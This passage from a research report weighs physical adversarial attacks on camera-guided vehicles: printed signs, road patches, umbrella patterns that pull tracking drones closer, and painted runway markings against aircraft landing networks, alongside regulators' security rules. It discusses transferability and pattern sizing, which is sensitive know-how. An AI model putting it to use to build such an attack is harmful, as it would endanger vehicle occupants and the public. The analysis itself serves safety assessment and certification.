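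Recent driving systems also respond differently to patches and altered image files. *Off the Rails (2026)* tested networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images. Patches lowered one network's driving score by no more than 3.3 per cent, while altered image files lowered it substantially. The paper attributes the difference to the limits of designing one patch for many scenes, not to the network's robustness. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms (2026)* still describes closed-loop tests on real hardware as a critical need.

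### Printed signs against cars on sale

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. But the broadest test on commercial cars found that most published attacks did not work on them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent car models. They did not know the cars' neural networks, so they computed the attack patterns on two public ones.

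The team drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 m away, on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. They ran each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network three times. Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs and the other 28 in none, an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. The original researchers averaged 51.6 per cent when they tried their patterns on unfamiliar networks.

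Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even when it had been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work whenever the car might detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once.

But memory cannot explain all the failures. All six attacks on stop sign recognition failed against the car without memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that remembered stop signs. Differences between the public and commercial networks probably mattered too. The cars also moved slowly enough to have about 22 seconds to detect each sign, so hiding a sign from a faster car might be easier.

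An airport database gives a landing system a stronger form of memory, because it stores the runway's position before the flight. But the database does not prevent a small error in the aircraft's estimated position relative to that runway.

Getting a published attack to work can take considerable effort, even with full knowledge of the network. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, an attack on traffic signs. They had to write much of the software themselves because the published paper and code left out details.

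The researchers' digital version of the attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time, close to the 78 per cent they got from the original code. With a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 55 per cent. In another digital test, the patterns' success rate fell from 70 per cent to 23 per cent after a change of perspective, and to between 7 and 18 per cent when several changes were combined. The researchers also stuck paper patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting had little effect, but a small change in camera angle could make the attack fail.

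Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that such attacks would be difficult on real roads without substantial resources and knowledge. They had limited time, studied one attack, and ran only a few informal physical tests. Their result is good evidence that a casual attacker would struggle, but weaker evidence about a well-funded team that could keep testing and correcting a pattern.

### Umbrellas against tracking drones

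Printed patterns have worked better against drones that follow a person. These drones draw a box around the person in the camera image and fly forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If a pattern makes the box shrink, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to exploit this. They flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what neural networks the drones used. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m from the person, and the DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 started about 2 m away. The table shows how often each drone came within a given distance.

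| Drone | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

These flights are strong evidence that a printed pattern can change how a commercial drone flies, even when the attacker has never seen the drone's neural network. The success rates are uncertain because there were few flights. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent.

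Only one umbrella design worked on the commercial drones, and it contained a shape like a standing person. The drones may have locked on to that shape as a smaller version of their target. The main results for these drones do not include flights with an ordinary picture of a person on the umbrella, so it is unclear how much the computed details contributed. In digital tests on four research networks, photographs of the real target averaged 36 per cent on the team's measure of success, compared with 54 per cent for the best computed patterns.

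The umbrella tests were also much easier for the attacker than an attack on a runway would be. A person can point an umbrella at the drone, so the pattern is barely foreshortened. In the example camera used earlier, an umbrella 1 m across covers about 300 pixels in each direction from 12 m away. A flat runway pattern would have to be 25 m wide and 480 m long to cover as many pixels from 300 m away on the glide path. Like the overhead tests on cars, the umbrella tests are more relevant to landing pads than to runways.

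An attacker can also move the pattern by putting it on a drone. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, put two printed patches on one small drone and used it to lead a second drone away from the person it was meant to follow. They worked in a laboratory and had full knowledge of the second drone's neural network, which used images of only 160 by 96 pixels.

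*Beyond Crash (2026)* tested a similar form of control on the ground by showing patches on a phone screen to a driving network on a physical test platform. In one setting, switching patches changed the average steering angle from 20.5 degrees left to 13.1 degrees right. Paint on a runway cannot change in response to the aircraft, and a screen or drone large enough to do so would be much easier to notice.

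### How much an attacker needs to know about the network

When a pattern is used against a network it was not designed to fool, the loss in its effect varies greatly. The percentages in the next table measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Same network | Different network |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of OpenPilot's lane network, simulated (Sato and colleagues) | At least 90% | 63% on average |
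| Stop and speed limit signs (Wang, Xie and colleagues) | 61 to 99% on research networks | 7% on commercial cars |
| Drone tracking, patterns designed to keep pulling the drone closer, digital (Xie and colleagues) | 54% | 4% |
| Drone tracking, simpler patterns, digital (Xie and colleagues) | 34% | 13% |

In the drone tests, the more powerful patterns were tailored more closely to one network and transferred less well to others, which suggests a trade-off. With these patterns and full knowledge of the network, Xie and colleagues brought a test drone within half a metre in every trial, although a person carried the drone as the software directed. The simpler patterns included the human shape that later worked on all three products.

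Attacks can transfer much better between networks that have more in common. Sato and Chen (2022) simulated attacks on four types of lane-detection network in *WIP: On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. Road patches made for one type moved a car using another type out of position in 48 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair.

Those figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. All four networks were trained on the same set of images, whereas a manufacturer is likely to use its own. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the car moved far enough to either side, and even without an attack the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path in 5 to 30 per cent of cases.

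Plain white lines were sometimes as effective as computed patches. They succeeded 95 and 93 per cent of the time against two of the networks, but only 48 per cent of the time against the most resistant one. The attackers used the networks' outputs to choose where to draw the lines, without seeing the networks' internal parameters. The painted strip that misled TaxiNet was also a plain shape. False lines may suit an attacker who knows little about the network, because any system that follows lines has to respond to them.

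An outsider could learn a lot about a certified landing or taxi system without obtaining its network. The cameras are visible on the aircraft, airports publish their layouts and approach angles, and operating manuals describe the conditions in which crews may use the system. Daedalean has published the size of the images its networks receive. To certify a system, a manufacturer must show evidence to the regulator, but it doesn't have to publish the network's parameters or training images.

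An attacker could try to extract the network from a purchased unit. Sato and colleagues say researchers have done this with Tesla's Autopilot. It would be harder with avionics, because they are expensive, have fewer buyers, and may run encrypted software. An employee could also leak the network, or somebody could steal it from the manufacturer's computers.

Certification could help an attacker who obtained a copy of the network. Changes to approved avionics software usually need further review, so the same network could stay in service for years on every aircraft with that software version. A pattern that worked on one copy should work on the others under the same viewing conditions. Secrecy makes an attack harder to prepare, but a manufacturer cannot safely assume that the network will stay secret for the life of the aircraft.

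### Which aircraft task is closest to the road tests

The next table compares the conditions in the car and drone tests with those an aircraft would meet. The aircraft figures come from the examples in earlier sections.

| Condition | Car | Small drone | Landing aircraft | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s in the commercial sign tests; up to highway speed in the road patch simulations | A few metres per second | About 70 m/s | About 10 m/s |
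| Distance to the pattern | 4 to 50 m | 2 to 12 m | 300 to 3,000 m | 5 to 50 m |
| Angle of the surface | Signs nearly face the camera; a road patch is 2 to 10 degrees below the horizontal | Umbrella faces the camera | About 3 degrees for a flat marking | 3 to 31 degrees for a flat marking |
| Repeatability of the path | High within a lane | Low, but the attacker can aim the umbrella | High on a published approach | High along a painted line |
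| Other checks | Driver; sometimes radar or lidar | Few in the tracking function | Pilot, inertial sensors, height sensor, often GPS or radio guidance | Crew, GPS, airport map, possibly lidar |

Taxiing is the closest match to the road tests. In both cases, the vehicle follows a painted line, the pattern lies flat a few tens of metres ahead, and the camera passes over almost the same ground each time. The landing roll has similar geometry but is much faster. An approaching aircraft also views the pattern at a shallow angle along a repeatable path, but from at least ten times as far away as most of the cars did.

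The road results still overstate the danger to a taxiing aircraft in some ways. Sato and colleagues counted a sideways movement of 0.735 m on a highway as a success. The aircraft in the earlier taxiing example has 3.5 m to spare on each side, so an attack would have to move it almost five times as far. Road attacks are dangerous partly because a driver has less than a second to respond, while the crew of an aircraft drifting slowly across a taxiway has longer to notice and brake. An attacker can also reach a public road much more easily than a taxiway.

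## The argument that such attacks are impractical

Someone can accept the road and drone results and still argue that nobody would manage such an attack on an aircraft, for five reasons: airports have guards, the pattern would be huge and visible, the attack would have too little time, crews and other sensors would catch the error, and an attacker has easier options. These arguments circulate without a named source. The closest published views come from specialists writing about landing radio, airport security or machine learning in general, and those specialists disagree.

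### What specialists have put in print

Lomas (2020), writing in *DEF CON 28* for the security-testing company Pen Test Partners, called it "unlikely" that anyone would fake an airport's landing signals. He reasoned that an attacker would need a powerful antenna very close to the airport, which was "likely to get you spotted by the police pretty quickly". His view supports the general point that practical obstacles matter, but he was not writing about cameras, and his reasoning is not evidence about painted patterns, which need no antenna.

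Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, from Mälardalen University in Sweden and the aircraft maker Saab, took deliberate attacks more seriously. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2020), they wrote that such attacks are "of specific interest for avionics in certain applications", and gave autonomous landing as the example. They did not describe an attack scenario or estimate the probability of an attack. Their remark shows that some avionics engineers think the question deserves study, but it is not evidence that an attack would succeed.

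Forsberg and colleagues also distinguished attacks on a network's training from attacks on a network in use. EASA and Daedalean, in their first joint report on neural networks (2020), had proposed a development process in which developers check training data as carefully as the rest of the design. Forsberg and colleagues judged that this process would make an attack during training unlikely. It would protect much less against a marking that appears on a runway after the network enters service.

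### Airports have guards

More than 90 per cent of the aviation professionals surveyed for EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety* (December 2024) agreed that security measures belong primarily on the ground, and almost 80 per cent agreed that the aircraft should not be the first line of defence. The survey, which contractors ran, was about security threats in general, not cameras.

The contractors' reasoning applies well to a painted pattern. An aircraft takes years to design and certify, and changing a fleet already in service costs far more than changing a procedure on the ground. An inspector who removes a pattern also protects every aircraft that lands afterwards, whatever software it runs.

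But ground staff can remove a pattern only if they find it and recognise it as a problem. Intruders reach runways every year, and some workers are allowed on them. For seven of their ten threat types, the contractors themselves list insiders as a factor that can weaken protection.

The study's 36 threat scenarios include laser attacks, sabotage and deliberately placed debris, but not deceptive markings. Debris is the nearest match, and the contractors attribute it only to insiders, although protesters have reached taxiways from outside. Airports already search for debris every day, so the argument about guards is strong for a loose sheet on a busy runway but weaker for paint that looks like a repair.

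### The pattern would be huge and visible

The geometry of an approach supports this argument, because a flat pattern would have to be tens of metres long to take effect early enough to shift the aircraft's path.

The best reply is that people can see a marking without realising that it could mislead a network. The strip that drew TaxiNet off a simulated runway was an ordinary airport marking, so a pilot would have had no reason to report it. Forsberg and colleagues worried that a landing system could mistake a motorway for a runway, which could happen even though people can easily see the motorway.

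The argument that a marking would have to be too large is also weak for taxiing, where a marking can be far smaller. An engineer who relies on this argument should say which phase of flight it covers.

### There is too little time

The short window limits how far an attack can move an aircraft, but it also leaves the crew little time to recover. How much the short window protects the aircraft depends on the decision height. In an ordinary instrument approach, about 17 seconds remain when the aircraft reaches that height. In the most advanced automatic landings, the decision height can be as low as 15 m, which leaves about 4 seconds. In such a landing, by the six-pixel benchmark, a 10 m pattern would begin to take effect just as the last planned chance to go around passed.

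Those automatic landings use radio guidance in fog, where an ordinary camera would show little. The comparison would be relevant to cameras if a developer let an autonomous aircraft make a similarly late decision in clear weather.

### Crews and other sensors would catch the error

For a crewed aircraft in clear weather, this is the most convincing of the five arguments. All 30 pilots in the simulator study noticed a large error in the glide path. *Wireless attacks on aircraft instrument landing systems* (2019), by the European Union's computer security team, CERT-EU, notes that faults in landing radio are a known hazard and that experienced pilots train extensively to deal with them. But camera guidance is too new for crews to have built up comparable experience.

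An aircraft without a crew has to rely on other equipment. Forsberg and colleagues sketched a landing system with several safeguards, though they had built only a small part of it. They designed the safeguards for errors in general, and some would work better than others against paint.

- **Three kinds of camera.** One records visible light and two record infrared, mainly to cope with snow, fog and rain. Dark paint gets hotter in the sun than pale paint, so even a heat image could show a large painted pattern. The software also merges the three images before the network receives them, so a pattern visible to one camera could remain in the merged picture. A separate network for each camera would provide a more independent check.
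- **A history monitor.** It compares each output with earlier ones, so, like the filters described earlier, it could miss an error that grows slowly.
- **A check without a neural network.** Conventional software looks for the runway's outline and compares it with the network's answer. A texture computed to exploit the network should have no special effect on this software, although a false edge line might mislead both.

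An attacker would have to get past all of these safeguards during the same approach, which would be much harder than fooling one network. But only aircraft designed with these safeguards have that protection, and Forsberg and colleagues concluded that building such monitors for a real safety-critical system would be extremely difficult.

Satellite navigation is another strong check, but the camera has to guide the aircraft without it when the signals fail or an attacker jams them.

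### An attacker has easier options

False radio signals are the best test of this argument because researchers have studied them in detail. An instrument landing system (ILS), the standard radio landing aid, uses one set of signals for sideways position and another for height. The receiver compares the strength of two tones in each set to measure how far the aircraft is from the correct path, but it cannot confirm that the signals come from the airport.

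*Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues, 2019) showed that false signals could control what real aviation receivers displayed. In tests of automatic landings in the X-Plane simulator, the false signals made the aircraft touch down between 18 m and more than 50 m to the side of the runway centreline. A sideways error of half a degree caused the 18 m offset. Changing the apparent glide path by a tenth of a degree made the aircraft land almost 800 m beyond the touchdown zone.

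A constant false angle has more effect on an ILS than on a camera. The ILS signals for left-right guidance come from antennas beyond the far end of the runway. If an aircraft touches down 2,060 m from them, a half-degree error amounts to 18 m sideways. For a camera system that measures its angle from the aiming point, the same error would shrink to less than 3 m by the time the aircraft is 300 m from that point.

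The radio tests had limits too. Sathaye and colleagues did not test on a real aircraft, partly because transmitting such signals in public is illegal, and they had not yet studied how commercial pilots would respond. In their tests, the guidance changed smoothly from true to false, whereas Lomas expected the cockpit display to show intermittent warnings. A test with a real aircraft's antennas and displays could help settle that disagreement.

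Lomas accepted that false signals could mislead an aircraft, but he doubted that anyone could send them near a real airport without getting caught. In his demonstration, a simulated Airbus A320 came out of cloud at 300 ft well to the left of the runway, while its instruments still showed it on the centreline. He expected a pilot with enough visibility to go around.

CERT-EU was more cautious about dismissing such attacks. It found the motive hard to imagine, given the preparation required, but wrote that "it would be a mistake to rule them out". It pointed to large-scale Russian interference with satellite navigation, which had made ships' instruments show positions at least 65 miles off. It also described places well outside the airport where an attacker could operate, which weakens Lomas's argument that an attacker would have to stand very close.

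| | False ILS signals | Painted pattern for a landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Real receivers, with simulated landings (Sathaye and colleagues) | Simulated flights and altered images; no published test on a real runway |
| Attacker's presence | Has to keep a transmitter running | Can leave before the aircraft arrives |
| Evidence left behind | Little, once the signal stops | The pattern itself |
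| Conditions that help most | Low cloud or fog, when the crew cannot see the runway | Clear daylight, when the crew usually can |
| Aircraft exposed in late 2026 | Airliners at most large airports | Almost none outside test programmes |

The argument that attackers have easier methods is close to decisive when the goal is to disrupt an airport. An attacker can stop traffic without computing a pattern to fool a neural network. CERT-EU notes that drones closed London's Gatwick airport for several days in December 2018. Radio interference is also a better-tested way to push a crewed airliner off its path than a visual attack, and it would affect far more aircraft.

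The argument is weaker when the easier method can't affect the same target. For example, false ILS signals have no effect on an aircraft that lands by camera at an airfield without an ILS. An attacker may also prefer a method that doesn't require them to be present when the aircraft arrives.

An easier attack also does not reduce the harm a harder one could do. If airports and manufacturers made radio and satellite guidance more secure, some attackers might turn to the camera. Manufacturers also want cameras as an independent check on those signals. To deceive an aircraft with such a check, an attacker sending false signals would also have to disable or mislead the camera, so insecure guidance signals would make the camera's security more important.

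Attackers have easier methods, which is a good reason to spend more effort on radio and satellite security today, but their existence does not justify certifying a landing camera without considering deliberate deception.

### What manufacturers and regulators ask for

Some companies that build aircraft systems have asked for stricter rules on attacks. Specialists from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman prepared the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). The association is a trade body for US manufacturers, and its cybersecurity subcommittee has a chair from GE Aerospace and a vice chair from Boeing.

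They warned that standards committees were working on unintentional errors but "not considering protections against intentional errors and attacks on AI/ML". They wanted SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 to cover security in the first edition of their certification standard. They argued that without such guidance, a manufacturer might be unable to show that its system was secure, and regulators could not approve it. Although a cybersecurity group can be expected to ask for such rules, its members' employers would have to comply with them.

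In its warning, the Aerospace Industries Association lists tampering with training data, introducing bias, extracting a model, and creating conditions in which the system bypasses its model. The warning is not specifically about painted patterns. The last item comes closest, because a pattern that made landing software switch off its guidance would have a similar effect. The warning describes the committees' work in February 2024, and later drafts may differ.

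EASA had already begun to ask for more in its concept paper on machine learning, which gives applicants three security objectives: identify the threats that machine learning introduces, document how they will reduce those threats, and verify that the protection works. The paper mentions "evasion" attacks, in which an attacker finds small changes to a network's inputs that cause large changes in its outputs.

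A visible patch only partly fits that description, because it changes a small area a great deal. An applicant who read the text narrowly might test altered image files but not markings on the ground. The paper is also preliminary, non-binding guidance. Still, EASA acknowledges in it that no protection has proved effective in every case, and takes the threat seriously enough to ask for systems that fail safely when someone attacks them in an unforeseen way.

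EASA has started to develop formal rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the specifications as technology-neutral, so they are not written specifically for landing cameras.

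EASA is responding to requirements that include Article 15 of the AI Act, which calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A draft European security standard, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, uses nearly the same wording and covers "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". A deceptive runway marking fits that wording well, because the camera turns it into an input. But the draft standard is for AI systems in general, so EASA would still have to decide what a manufacturer of landing systems must test.

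EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply its general framework to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards these more specific requirements. In a 2026 paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA included robustness testing in the evidence it expects for AI systems. Such testing could include deceptive markings, but a developer could also limit it to weather, lighting and sensor faults.

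### Whether security rules cover a painted surface

Existing aircraft security rules use the term "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". EASA introduced rules on such interactions in 2020, and the US FAA proposed similar ones for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024).

The FAA takes its definition from RTCA, a US standards organisation. The definition covers human actions that could affect an aircraft through unauthorised access to its information or system interfaces, or unauthorised use, disruption or modification of them. It includes malware and the effects of external systems, but "does not include physical attacks ...".

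The case against including a painted pattern in the definition is stronger than the case for it. Paint is not electronic, the attacker gains no access to the aircraft's systems, and the definition excludes physical attacks. The case for including it is that somebody puts it there deliberately, and that a camera is arguably an interface through which information enters the aircraft's systems.

The FAA's wording leaves some doubt about what "physical" means. A footnote gives jamming as an example of a physical attack, but the main text excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", as if they were separate things. Neither mentions painted surfaces. The FAA's examples of sources of vulnerabilities include maintenance laptops, USB devices and GPS data, but not cameras.

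The FAA leaves some physical threats to other federal agencies, but its examples, contaminating fuel and cutting wires, require access to the aircraft. An attacker can paint a runway without that access, so the threat could be missed if the aircraft manufacturer considers only electronic attacks and the airport checks only whether its markings are legible and its pavement is clear.

The proposal also leaves out small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient. Daedalean has flown its landing guidance on both. For large aircraft, the FAA was still setting security conditions one design at a time in June 2026. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* describes a condition that deals with unauthorised access from inside a modified Dassault Falcon 900EX.

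Even if such attacks are impractical, a manufacturer can't ignore a wrong runway position, because ordinary safety rules require it to consider what happens when a system gives false guidance, whatever the cause. EASA's contractors likewise observe that only intent distinguishes a failure caused by an attack from an accidental one.

Intent does change the probability, though. Suppose a marking misleads a network at one airport in 10,000. A safety analysis based on chance might treat the problem as rare. An attacker who knew which marking caused the problem could try to reproduce that marking at a chosen airport, where the one-in-10,000 figure would no longer describe the risk.

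### Unlikely or unassessed

A developer can reasonably conclude that an attack with paint is too unlikely to need special protection, but only after describing the attack, estimating its likelihood and potential harm, and recording the assumptions. The FAA proposes similar steps for electronic threats. The Aerospace Industries Association wants the effort to be in proportion to the risk, so an assessment of an unlikely threat could be short.

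Leaving the attack unassessed is different from finding that its risk is low, even if the developer adds no protection in either case. If the developer omits paint from the assessment because it isn't electronic, nobody has estimated the probability or the harm. A reader of the security documents could easily mistake the omission for a finding of low risk.

The difference matters when the system changes. Suppose a developer rejects an attack that uses a flat 10 m pattern because the pattern would reach six pixels tall in the example camera only at 309 m, after Daedalean's guidance has ended at about 560 m. If the developer later fits a camera with twice the focal length in pixels, and the network processes the image at full resolution, the pattern reaches six pixels at about 620 m, while the guidance is still active. With the original calculation on file, including the camera, pattern size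 and benchmark it used, the developer would know to repeat it before approving the new camera.
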